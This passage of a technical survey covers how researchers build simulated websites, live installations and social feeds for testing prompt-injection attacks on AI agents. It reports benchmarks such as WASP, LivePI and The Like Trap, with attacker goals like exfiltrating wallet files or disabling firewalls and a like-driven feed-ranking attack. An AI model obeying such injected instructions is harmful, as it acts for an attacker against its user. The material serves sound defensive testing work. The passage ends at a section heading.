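- *Pages with state.* State is everything the site remembers, including the replies, who is signed in and what is in the basket. On a site without it, an agent could press "Sign in" and nothing would change, so the tester couldn't tell whether an attack had worked.
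- *Places an outsider could write to.* On a forum these include replies and usernames, but not the menu or the sign-in form.
- *An injection* in one of those places.
- *A benign control*, the same thread with an ordinary reply where the hostile one would be.
- *A checker*, a program that examines each run and decides separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal and the attacker's.

The checker needs separate verdicts on the user's goal and the attacker's because an agent can achieve both, for example by naming the right laptop and also giving away an email address. It can also achieve neither, perhaps because it ran out of steps. A tester who checked only the attacker's goal would count that failure as successful resistance.

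The pages are the hardest part to obtain. Researchers can host sites modeled on real types of site, clone particular sites closely, have a coding agent write new ones, have a model predict each page as it is needed, or use a real installation they control.

### WASP: self-hosted copies

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) hosted two sites on their own servers: a copy of GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems, and an open-source forum that resembles Reddit. Both came from an existing benchmark and contained pages scraped from the original sites.

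WASP criticizes earlier tests for giving the attacker a whole page, since someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without steering any agent. In WASP, the attacker can only open issues, write posts and add comments, and can't see inside the agent. All 21 attacker goals are possible on the two sites and would do real damage, such as deleting a project, adding the attacker as its owner or changing the email address on an account. WASP pairs each goal with two easy user tasks and two forms of injection.

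The injection is either plain text or a link with the attacker's instructions in a part of the address that the server ignores. Some agents remember nothing from earlier pages but still see the current page's address, so the instructions stay in view after they click the link.

WASP measures two success rates. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent began to follow the injection, and fixed rules check the site's final state to determine whether the agent completed the attacker's goal. The table gives results for agents with no added warning in the system prompt.

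| Model and page representation | Began to follow | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, tree and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| o1, accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
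| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

Across all configurations, including those with a warning, agents began to follow the injection in 16.7 to 85.7 percent of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 16.7 percent. o1 had the highest rates in the study, even though OpenAI had trained it to give the lowest priority to text labelled as tool output and WASP delivered every page to it under that label.

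Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between the two rates "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first action after reading the injection served the attacker in nearly half the cases, but it then often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's task. The agents they tested on ordinary tasks from the same two sites completed at most 21 percent, so it isn't surprising that they rarely finished an attack that took several steps.

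The completion rate therefore depends on the agent's skill as well as its resistance. A more capable agent could complete more attacks without being any easier to fool. All the models in WASP date from early 2025 or before, so its low completion rates are weak evidence about current agents. Agents using GPT-5 completed about half of StakeBench's indirect attacks, although those attacks were also closer to what the user wanted.

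WASP makes some things easy for the attacker. Each run starts by sending the agent to the page with the injection, which skips the delivery step. The main results also assume that the attacker knows the user's request and can refer to it. When the researchers removed that reference, the share of runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to follow fell from 50.0 to 32.1 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 22.6 to 7.1 percent. (Both agents had a warning in the system prompt.)

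### High-fidelity clones

Two sites can't represent the variety of the web. The 153 clones in *WebHarbor* cover many more types of site and imitate specific real sites, including their layout and product pictures. Nobody could rebuild all of Amazon, so the contributors started from a list of tasks and built only what those tasks required. Coding agents explored each real site and wrote a copy with its own database. People then compared the copy with the original, tried every task and reported faults to the agents.

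In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. The coding agents had often missed these problems. Each site went through two or three rounds of review at one to two hours a round, which implies roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole collection. The project took 57 people about five months.

The clones are easy to reset because each one can return its database to a saved starting point. They also let agents sign in, which makes it possible to test attacks on a user's account. Of the 3,518 tasks, 1,117 require signing in and 1,253 make a lasting change to the site. But an injection may direct an agent to a page that no ordinary task needed, such as the form for changing a password. If the clone lacks that page, the attack fails no matter what the agent does.

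### Websites written by a coding agent

Testers can get far more sites by leaving out the human reviewers. For *WEBLICA*, an Apple project, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had the coding tool Claude Code write 310 sites for broad skills such as filling in forms, and another 2,500 for narrower skills such as opening a particular kind of menu. They gave it a random subject and visual style for each site because the sites otherwise came out much alike. The sites have no server behind them and store shopping baskets and form entries in the browser. Loading, resetting or acting on a page takes 50 to 150 milliseconds.

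The project also recorded 15,600 real websites. The software saves everything a site sends during a visit and replays it offline. This preserves the site's real appearance, but the agent can only see recorded responses, so recordings are poorly suited to testing purchases or password changes.

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows better checking because it builds each site from an explicit plan. Language models first write the plan as a finite state machine, which lists every state the site can be in, the actions available in each state and the state each action leads to. A coding agent then builds the site from it. A program can search the plan for every route to a goal, replay each route in a browser and discard those that fail. With 29 sites, this produced 11,663 working trajectories, each a recorded series of steps that completes a task.

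The cost was about 4 cents per trajectory, compared with 15 cents to a dollar for earlier collections from real websites. Planning and building the 29 sites took $109 of the $447 total, or less than $4 per site. Most of the rest paid for written reasoning for each step, which a security test doesn't need. The 4-cent figure makes the method look somewhat cheaper than it is, because many trajectories are different routes through the same task. When the researchers kept one route per task, they had 1,215 trajectories, at about 37 cents each.

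In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to make generated sites less tidy. One agent plans a task, another builds a site for it, and a third repairs the site and adds nuisances found on the real web, such as pop-up ads, cookie notices and slow loading. A fourth agent checks the task by following the intended solution in a browser, and 934 of 1,260 tasks passed this check.

The realism of these invented sites is hard to measure directly, but one sign of it is that training on them improves a model's performance on real sites. After training on Weblica's generated sites, a small model's average success on three live-web benchmarks rose from 24.8 to 35.6 percent. This suggests that navigating the generated sites is similar to navigating real ones, but it doesn't show that their comments and reviews resemble the text in which an attacker would hide an injection.

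### Making generated sites hostile

All three generators are meant for training agents or measuring their abilities, so their sites contain no attackers. A tester has to add several things to make the sites hostile.

Each page needs a record of who could have written each part of it, because a generated forum's code may treat users' replies as fixed text, just like the menu. The tester should mark the replies as text that outsiders could write and plant injections only there. The tester then has to confirm that each injection still appears in the version of the page that the agent receives. Weblica's agents, for example, see only screenshots and the page's address, so they would never receive text in an HTML comment.

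The attacker's goal must also be achievable in the simulation. A site that stores everything in the visitor's browser has no private messages to steal and nowhere to send stolen data. The tester can add invented personal data, a signed-in account and a second local server that acts as the attacker's website and records what it receives.

The checker usually needs the most work. WebForge checks only the final answer, so that agents are free to reach it in different ways. An agent that opened the attacker's link along the way would still pass if its answer was right. Weblica uses a language model to judge success, and its verdicts matched people's 88 percent of the time. In a hostile test, such a judge may read the same planted text as the agent and be misled by it. Fixed rules that inspect the site's data avoid this problem, but they can't easily judge whether an agent's written advice has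 shifted.

AutoWebWorld's plans would be especially useful for checking whether an attack can succeed. A tester could add the attacker's goal as one more state and have the program search for a route to it from the page with the injection. If no route exists, the case can't test resistance, because even an agent that obeyed the injection couldn't reach the goal.

### Pages predicted by a web world model

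A web world model takes the current page and the agent's action, such as a click, and generates the page that would probably follow. If an agent reading a forum thread about laptops clicked on a poster's name, the model would generate a made-up profile page. Testers don't have to build a site in advance, and they could switch from simulating a forum to simulating a bank without writing any code.

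A model that generates pages during a test may not keep track of the facts. It could show a laptop at £880 on one page and £940 on the next, or forget that the agent had signed in. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* that practice material generated from a learned model of the agent's environment, as in DreamGym, can contain inconsistent states and task completions that nobody can verify. Every new page also requires a call to the model, and two runs may differ unless the tester saves the pages.

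In security tests, the injection can also affect the world model, which is usually a language model too and reads the injection when it predicts the next page. The world model might omit the hostile reply, reword it, or follow it and show a successful sign-in that the agent never carried out. The tester would then be measuring the behaviour of both the world model and the agent.

Zhang and colleagues combine fixed code with a model in their own training sites. The fixed code handles ordinary actions such as scrolling and opening links. When an action should change stored data, such as placing an order, the model proposes the change, and a program accepts it only if it follows the site's rules. A tester using this design could keep the hostile reply in the fixed part, where the model couldn't alter it.

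### LivePI: a real installation

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, instead simulated as little as possible. They rented a server and installed OpenClaw, the assistant program that many Moltbook agents run on. They connected OpenClaw to real email and chat services through test accounts, and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

LivePI varies three things:

- *Seven input surfaces*, the places where hostile content enters: WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, email, a local document, a code repository, and a tutorial on Gist, a site for sharing short files.
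- *Twelve attack families*, the ways of presenting the request. Ten are text templates, such as a harmful last item in a checklist or a forged record of approval. The others are a direct message in a group chat and code that runs when the agent installs a package.
- *Five goals*: send out wallet files, turn off the firewall and automatic updates, download and run a stranger's script, send a summary of the inbox to an outsider, and transfer cryptocurrency.

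Only 169 of the 420 possible combinations were feasible. An attack counted as successful if the hostile content affected the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent emails, transactions and security settings when achieving the goal should have left a trace there.

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
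|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Attacks through group chats succeeded every time because OpenClaw, by default, accepted requests from anyone in the group and passed them to the model with the same label as the owner's messages. The model therefore had little chance of telling a stranger from its user. This is a serious flaw in the product, but the group chat results barely measure how well each model resists injection. Without the group chats, Claude Opus 4.6's attack success rate falls from 10.7 to 1.9 percent (3 of 154 cases), while GPT-5.3-Codex's falls only from 27.2 to 20.1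 percent.

The best argument for testing a real installation is that a simulation with a made-up chat tool could easily have missed that flaw, since its designers would probably have labelled the messages correctly.

Results for the other surfaces also need to be interpreted separately. The repository cases test whether an agent will run a stranger's code, and these attacks can succeed without the model obeying any planted text. For the local document, the user asked the agent to complete every item on a to-do list, so the harmful item the attacker had added looked like part of the job. But the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the Gist tutorial, where the same ten templates failed completely against four of the five models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack repeated runs and confidence intervals, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

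### Choosing between the five

The costs below are those the projects published or that follow from their figures.

| Source of pages | Scale | Cost | Reset | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted copies (WASP) | 2 sites, 84 cases | Not published | Slow, because the server software is heavy | Real kinds of software and scraped content, but few sites |
| Clones (WebHarbor) | 153 sites, 3,518 tasks | 57 people, about five months | Fast return to a saved database | Close in appearance, limited to planned tasks |
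| Coding agent (Weblica, AutoWebWorld, WebForge) | 2,810 sites; 29 sites; 934 tasks | Under $4 per site for AutoWebWorld | Fast, 50 to 150 milliseconds for Weblica | Working but invented sites |
| Web world model | No fixed limit | At least one model call per new page | Easy, but pages may differ between runs | Wide variety, unreliable facts |
| Real installation (LivePI) | 1 installation, 169 cases | Not published | Files are easy to restore, but sent messages are not | Real software and services |

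A developer about to release an agent would learn most from testing it on a real installation, because faults in the surrounding software also matter. Comparing many kinds of injection takes thousands of runs from identical starting points, which require far fewer resources on generated sites. A sensible testing programme would use generated sites to find weaknesses and then try the most damaging attacks on a real installation.

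### Turning the laptop thread into 1,000 tests

A single hostile reply in a single thread shows only what happens in that thread. To get 1,000 cases, a tester could vary three things:

| What varies | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The thread | Laptops, prices, posters and visual style | 20 |
| The user's request | Best liked under £900, longest battery life, quietest fan and so on | 5 |
| One reply in the thread | One benign version and nine hostile versions | 10 |

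The threads and requests make 100 base tasks, each with ten versions. The nine hostile replies pair each of three attacker goals with each of three kinds of text. The goals are to get the agent to recommend the attacker's laptop, open an outside link, or sign in to a price checker. The kinds of text are an order, a false statement, and a persuasive suggestion. Each combination appears 100 times.

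Within a base task, only the content of that one reply may change. Its position and approximate length must stay the same, as must the other thirty-nine replies, the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, the page representation and the step limit. Otherwise a persuasive reply might seem to work better than an order only because it was nearer the top. The position can still vary between threads, so that the result doesn't depend on a single spot.

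The laptop the attacker promotes has to be a wrong answer to the user's request. If the user wants a machine under £900 and tells the agent to rely on the maker's website for prices, the attacker's laptop could be listed there at £1,050. The benign reply should mention the same laptop, since some agents will choose it by mistake even without an injection. Suppose an agent recommends it in 4 of the 100 benign runs and in 54 of the 300 runs where the attacker is promoting it. The attack's success rate is 18 percent, but the injection accounts for only about 14 points of that.

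A generated forum will contain mistakes, and some will make the task impossible. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 unrepaired sites, including broken links, missing buttons and prices that disagreed between pages. Only 48.6 percent of the tasks were feasible, but automatic checking and repair raised that to 94.8 percent. If WebForge's pass rate of 74.1 percent applied to the laptop forum, the tester would need to generate about 135 base tasks to keep 100.

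The tester can check each base task in this order:

1. A program follows every link, compares every price with the site's data and confirms that the request has exactly one right answer.
2. A script carries out the correct solution in a browser, on the benign version and on all nine hostile ones. This catches injections that accidentally cover a button or push a reply off the page.
3. Another script does what the attacker wants, and the checker must report a successful attack. If it doesn't, a rate of zero would mean nothing.
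4. A capable agent tries the benign versions. The tester examines any task it never completes, and repairs or drops faulty ones before running the attacks, so that the results can't influence the choice.

There is less evidence than the total of 1,000 suggests. If one combination of goal and text succeeds in 10 of its 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, if the runs are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs share 20 threads from the same generator, so they aren't fully independent. Adding threads would reduce the uncertainty more than adding wordings of the same reply.

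Running the agents may well cost more than building the forum. Gemini 3 Pro used an average of 133,000 input tokens on each of WebForge's easiest tasks and more than a million on each of its hardest. At the lower figure, 1,000 runs would use 133 million input tokens, and repeating each run to account for the model's randomness would multiply that.

### Keeping tests off the live internet

An agent that follows an injection may email a stranger, upload a file or attack another website. Isolating the test environment keeps these actions from reaching real people or systems. It also makes results easier to repeat, because changes to outside websites can't affect the test.

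The tester puts the agent's browser and the simulated sites on a closed network. Web addresses in the test lead to local servers, including the simulated attacker's server, and the network blocks all other connections. If the model runs on a company's servers, the software that calls it needs one permitted connection, which the browser and other tools should not share. If the agent can also run commands or send email, the block has to cover those tools as well as the browser. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach an outside address with every tool and confirm that each attempt fails.

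Recorded sites need particular care because their pages often send background requests to advertising and analytics companies. Kar and colleagues supply made-up responses to these requests and replay each site with the network cut off, so a request missing from the recording fails instead of reaching the real site.

LivePI, a 2026 evaluation, could not use this kind of isolation because its agent had to send real email and move real cryptocurrency. The researchers limited the possible damage instead. They used test accounts, fictional personal files that they restored before each run, and transfers of only 0.0001 SOL. They deleted the hostile Gists afterwards, but other people's agents could in principle have read those pages while they were online.

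## Building simulated feeds and ranking systems

A simulated website can show every agent the same page, but a social platform chooses different posts for each account and changes its choices as people react. Pasting a hostile post into a saved feed shows whether an agent will follow the post's instructions. To learn whether the post would have reached the agent, the tester also has to simulate how the platform chooses posts.

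Suppose the person who wrote the hostile reply in the laptop thread also publishes it on a social platform, where the user's agent checks the feed several times a day. Besides the parts that every hostile environment needs, such as a user task and a checker, the simulation needs:

- *A pool of posts* much larger than one screen, so that the hostile post has to compete for a place.
- *Accounts* with profiles, followers and a history.
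- *A feed ranking*, the rule by which the platform chooses which posts a reader sees.
- *Reactions*, such as likes, votes and replies, that change later rankings.
- *Time*, so that posts age and readers arrive at different hours.

The agent's own behaviour can then affect what it reads. If it likes a post about cheap laptops, the platform may later show it similar posts. A hostile post that ranked too low for the first feed may appear in the twentieth.

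### OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which language models play the users of X or Reddit. A database holds the accounts, posts, follows and likes. Each time step stands for three minutes, and a clock activates some users based on how active each tends to be at that hour. The ranking system picks posts for them. A model then reads those posts, along with the user's profile and past actions, and chooses from up to 21 actions, including commenting, following, muting and doing nothing. The software records the result, so the next user activated sees a slightly different platform.

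The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score" based on a formula that Reddit has disclosed. A post with *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes, submitted at time *t* in seconds, scores

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000,

where *t*₀ is a fixed date in 2005. A post gains one point for every 12.5 hours by which it is newer, and an older post needs ten times as many net votes to make up that point. Early votes are therefore worth the most to an attacker, since the first ten add as much as the next ninety. The very first matters more still. A post with no net votes scores zero, which puts it below every post with even one net upvote, however old.

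The X version ranks posts from followed accounts by their likes. It ranks other posts by multiplying how recent the post is, how many followers its author has, and how similar it is to the user's profile and recent posts. To measure similarity, a model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The follower factor stays at 1 up to about 1,000 followers and reaches 2 only at a million.

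The largest OASIS run simulated a million users over 60 time steps and took a week on 24 high-end graphics processors. An ordinary user had a 1 percent chance of being activated at each step, so ordinary users averaged 0.6 turns each, and about 55 percent were never activated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent. A tester interested in one agent's feed can simulate far fewer users. A run with 300 users and 30 steps took 26 minutes on a single processor.

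To check OASIS, Yang and colleagues recreated 198 cases in which a post had spread on the real platform, using the profiles, follower links and activity patterns of the people involved. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 percent. It reached a similar number of users, but through shorter chains of reposts, so OASIS may understate how far an injection could travel from one account to the next. Most posts stopped spreading early when the researchers removed the ranking system, and the simulation matched the real platform less closely when every user was always active. A simulated hostile feed that leaves out ranking or users' activity times is therefore likely to misrepresent how injections reach agents.

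OASIS has no organised attackers by default. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) points out that OASIS users are short-sighted and can't coordinate. It adds private channels, shared memory and group reflection for malicious accounts. A tester would need something similar to imitate an attacker who upvotes a post from several accounts, as Zenity's researchers did on Moltbook.

### TrendSim and poisoned trending topics

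Many platforms also have a list of trending topics that every user can see, so a comment there can reach people who don't follow its author. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of page with 1,000 users modelled on real accounts from the Chinese platform Weibo. In the simulation, visits to a topic rise exponentially, level off at a peak and then decline over at most 16 hours. The comments with the most likes appear first, and users can read comments finished moments before they arrive.

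The researchers ran TrendSim on ten topics, with no attackers and with attackers making up 10, 30 and 50 percent of participants. The attackers wrote rumours, insults or comments meant to undermine trust in society. After each action, a language model rated the simulated user's mood and confidence in society from 0 to 1. The attacks were aimed at people and contained no instructions to AI agents, so TrendSim is useful here mainly for its design.

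| Attackers | Average mood | Average social confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.681 |
| 10% | 0.614 | 0.643 |
| 30% | 0.617 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.635 |
| 50%, with a filter for hostile comments | 0.620 | 0.650 |

The first 10 percent of attackers did nearly all the damage, and five times as many added very little. This may be because users first see only the top few comments, so a small number of well-liked hostile ones may be enough. These differences are small compared with those between topics. The filter recovered only about a quarter of the lost mood and a third of the lost confidence, though Zhang and colleagues call it effective in most cases. On topics that were already negative, both scores were slightly lower with the filter than without it.

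### A ranking rule that rewards likes

TrendSim's attackers could count on every user seeing the topic. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, published in September, asked how an attacker could reach one agent whose feed depends on its interests. The agent manages a person's account and can like posts. The platform scores each post *p* for user *u* as

score(*u*, *p*) = sim(*u*, *p*) × (1 + average of sim(*p*, *q*) over recently liked posts *q*),

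where sim is cosine similarity. Xing and colleagues attribute this rule to OASIS, although the formula printed in the 2024 paper has no term for likes. They argue that large platforms use similar components, but how those platforms combine them is mostly secret.

The second factor creates a feedback loop. When the agent likes a post, similar posts score higher and appear more often, which gives the agent more chances to like them. Suppose a user's profile is about laptops for programming. An ordinary post on that subject has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile, and a hostile post about a price-checking service has 0.70. The agent then likes five posts from the same attacker on topics between the two subjects. These posts have a similarity of 0.95 to the hostile post and 0.60 to the ordinary one.

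| Post | Score before any likes | Score after five likes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.80 × (1 + 0.60) = 1.28 |
| Hostile | 0.70 | 0.70 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.37 |

The hostile post now ranks higher, although neither post nor the user's profile has changed.

An attacker can extend this into a chain of stages. First-stage posts closely match the user's interests, and each later stage is slightly further from them. The attacker can publish every post on the same day and never return, because the ranking rule will show the stages in order. First-stage posts score highest at the start, and likes on each stage raise the scores of posts in the next.

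### How far the chain can drift

The chain can't drift indefinitely, because the first factor in the score keeps falling. Let *s* be the similarity between the user and the last ordinary post that would make the platform's retrieval shortlist. Let *x* be the similarity between the user and posts in the final stage.

Once the agent's recent likes all come from that stage, those posts resemble the liked ones almost perfectly, and each scores about *x* × (1 + 1) = 2*x*. The ordinary post at the edge also gets some benefit from the likes, since it and the liked posts all bear some resemblance to the user. Xing and colleagues estimate its similarity to the liked posts as *s* × *x*, which gives it a score of *s*(1 + *sx*). The hostile posts keep their place if

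2*x* ≥ *s*(1 + *sx*), or *x* ≥ *s* / (2 − *s*²).

For *s* = 0.8, the floor is 0.8 / 1.36, or about 0.59. A post at 0.59 would normally miss a shortlist that ends at 0.8, but after the right likes it can stay on the list. The floor is higher when ordinary posts match the user more closely. For *s* = 0.9, it is about 0.76.

These numbers are cosine similarities, so 0.59 doesn't mean that 59 percent of the subject matter is the same. Whether a post with that score could be about something harmful depends on the embedding model and the user's profile.

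The derivation also assumes that the agent sees the whole shortlist and prefers the hostile posts, that posts within a stage are nearly alike, and that ordinary posts are spread evenly around the user's interests. Real posts cluster by topic, which can hinder or help the chain. Ordinary posts near the chain get the same boost as the hostile ones, but an agent that likes those ordinary posts also advances the chain.

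### The experiment and its results

Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 user profiles and a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts. For each user, a language model wrote 200 hostile posts, 40 for each of five stages, by rewording ordinary posts that already matched the user's profile. The rewording added something that might attract likes, such as a stronger opening or a claim of expertise. In each of 400 rounds, the platform shortlisted the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them, chosen at random. It based the like term on the agent's five most recent likes and removed posts the agent had already liked.

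The table shows averages per user. The middle column gives the round in which posts from the last stage first filled half the feed. The last two columns count hostile posts that were too far from the user's profile to make the shortlist without the like term.

| Model running the agent | Last stage filled half the feed | Reached the shortlist through likes | Of those, liked by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
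| Qwen 3.5 9B | Round 178.5 | 57.3 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Round 187.7 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Round 208.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Round 222.4 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Round 233.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Round 247.2 | 54.6 | 36.6 |

So between a quarter and a third of the 200 hostile posts reached the shortlist only because of what the agent had liked. (For GPT-5.4-nano, the paper elsewhere gives round 185.0 for what appears to be the same run, so small differences between models shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

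An agent can contribute to the attack's feedback loop without being easy to persuade or preferring hostile posts, as long as it likes some of them. GPT-5.4-nano liked 12.3 percent of the closest ordinary posts it saw and 9.0 to 13.7 percent of the hostile ones, depending on how the attacker had reworded them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates were also nearly equal.

For a user whose shortlist would normally end at a similarity of 0.8, the last stage was at 0.68, well above the theoretical floor. When the researchers moved it to 0.60, it took until round 246 to fill half of GPT-5.4-nano's feed, compared with round 185 at 0.68. Only about 13 of its 40 posts reached the shortlist through likes, down from 20.

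The gradual chain was less essential than the theory suggests. Posts from the final stage alone still reached 40 of the 50 users, because some ordinary posts were close enough to serve the same purpose as the earlier stages. Adding those stages raised the number to all 50.

The researchers also ran the attack against OpenClaw, and hostile posts again took up a large share of the feed. In another test, they showed the agent its own recent likes. The number of likes shown mattered less than what the agent was told to do with them. Telling it to prefer similar posts sped up the attack, while telling it to look for novelty slowed the attack and let fewer hostile posts in. An agent's owner could use the novelty instruction as an easy partial defence.

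### What The Like Trap leaves out

The main experiment ends at delivery. The hostile posts were reworded ordinary posts with no instructions for the agent, and liking them harmed nobody, so the results are not an attack success rate in the sense of the earlier tests. To measure that rate, a tester would have to put an injection in the last stage and record what the agent did with it.

The simulated platform also made hostile posts easier to deliver. It ignored popularity and had only one user, so no one else's likes could push ordinary posts up or hostile ones down. The attacker knew the target's profile, which is realistic for a public biography, but preparing 200 posts for every target would limit how many people an attacker could pursue.

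Leaving out recency probably matters most. If an agent checked its feed every 30 minutes, as on Moltbook, the last stage would need about four to five days to fill half the feed. The experiment added no new posts to its pool in that time, whereas on Moltbook spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes. OASIS's recency factor falls to zero when a post's age reaches about 172. If age is counted in rounds, the factor would reach zero before the last stage filled half the feed for any of the six models. An attacker could repost the chain to keep it fresh, but hundreds of similar posts from a few accounts might well trigger a spam filter, which the simulation also lacked.

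### Choosing the settings

Even a simple feed involves choices that can change the result more than the wording of an injection does. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of three such choices with 13,835 simulated users in OASIS. The researchers were studying ways to get people to read more news, but an attacker would want to make the same changes to the feed. At each of 20 steps, every user received 40 real posts from X. The researchers counted how often users liked, reposted or commented on news, or followed a news account.

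| Change to the 40-post feed | News actions per user per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.027 |
| Two news posts in random positions | 0.227 |
| The same, under celebrities' names | 0.347 |
| Four news posts in random positions | 0.363 |
| Two news posts, in first and third place | 1.618 |

Doubling the number of added posts raised engagement by 60 percent, while moving two posts to the top multiplied it by seven. All the simulated users ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the whole feed at once, so the position effect may be larger or smaller for other agents. Still, a tester who always puts the hostile post first could get a very different result from one who places it at random.

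A builder can base each of the main settings on real data:

- *Share of hostile posts.* Hostile posts made up about 9 percent of the pool in The Like Trap. Hand-checked samples from a live platform give a better starting point. At the 2.6 percent that Riegler and Gautam found on Moltbook, a feed of 15 posts would contain no hostile post about two-thirds of the time if they were evenly spread. They often come in bursts, so the builder should copy their timing as well as their average share.
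- *Position.* The builder can save real feeds at regular intervals and record where hostile posts appear and how long they stay. If the platform doesn't disclose its ranking rule, these records can show whether the simulated rule produces similar movements.
- *Account reputation.* The age, followers and past scores of accounts that have posted hostile content show what an attacker typically has to work with. A separate test can give the attacker a hijacked popular account.
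- *Replies and votes.* Recorded threads show how many replies posts get and how quickly votes arrive. Some replies should warn about the hostile post, as agents on Moltbook did.
- *The agent's memory.* This should match the product under test, including what it saves between visits. An agent that starts afresh each time can still be drawn into the like loop, because the platform remembers its likes.

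The builder should fit these settings to one period of data and check them against another, because a simulation fitted to January's feed may reproduce that feed well and still be badly wrong about February's.

### Simulated users that conform and exaggerate

Recorded posts can't react to anything new, so many simulations have language models play the other users. These models don't always behave like people. In one OASIS experiment, modeled on an earlier one with human readers, comments started with one like, one dislike or neither. Simulated users and people responded similarly to the initial like. After an initial dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while simulated users tended to add more dislikes. A tester who relied on simulated votes could therefore overestimate how easily an attacker can bury an honest reply with one early dislike.

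Simulated users can also turn into caricatures. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real X users and compared the replies with what those users had written. Some models received only the user's political leaning, and others received the user's biography and past posts. With the fuller information, the share of DeepSeek's replies that fitted a Republican user's views rose from about 45 to 95 percent. But when models played politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. More detail also made the replies more toxic. A builder therefore can't assume richer profiles will make a simulated crowd more realistic.

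*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six criteria for valid social simulation and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. Its percentages exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

| Criterion | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Simulated people differ from one another | 85.4% |
| Interaction | They respond to each other, not to totals supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
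| Memory | They retain and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push them towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher checks results against data from real people, not just a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. When the researchers repeated five well-known kinds of experiment under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

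TrendSim shows why minimal control is hard to achieve. Its prompt for updating a user's mood includes the statement that what the character reads affects their state of mind, so a fall in mood after hostile comments may partly reflect the model following that hint. OASIS does better on realism because it compared the spread of posts with real cases.

The PIMMUR paper tested unawareness by giving six recent models the instructions from each study and asking them to infer its purpose. They were right 65.2 percent of the time. That doesn't prove a model would work out the purpose without being asked, or change its behaviour if it did. The problem still matters for security tests, because an agent that recognises an artificial feed may be more careful there than on a real one.

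### The case for using simulations anyway

Li and colleagues accept that simulated users can't replace people, so they use simulations to compare many designs cheaply and choose the most promising for a human trial. The simulation only has to rank the designs in roughly the right order. To check theirs, they compared the effect of adding news posts with the effect found in an earlier human study. Both effects went in the same direction, and each extra percentage point of news in the feed produced a similar gain in attention.

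That check supports only part of their results. The human study included neither the celebrity names nor the move to the top of the feed, so the largest effect in the simulation remains untested on people. The two studies measured attention differently, one by news watching and the other by likes and similar actions. Li and colleagues also left out the 1,165 simulated users who never reacted to anything, although real platforms have many silent readers.

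Security testers can also answer doubts about realism by running the actual product in the simulated feed, because the reader they care about is itself an AI agent. The doubts then apply mainly to the other accounts. If those accounts represent people, testers can replay recorded posts and votes, and use models only to write replies to the hostile post. On a platform like Moltbook, many of the other accounts are agents too, so language models are the right choice to play them, provided they run with the same software, instructions and memory as the agents on the real site.

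## How test attacks are written, by people and by machines

The source of the hostile text in a simulated site or feed can change the attack success rate from zero to well over half. Testers can fill in a fixed template, copy injections from real pages, hold an attack-writing competition, or have a program write attacks and revise them after each failure. Only contestants and programs can adapt their attacks to what the agent does.

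### Templates and copied injections

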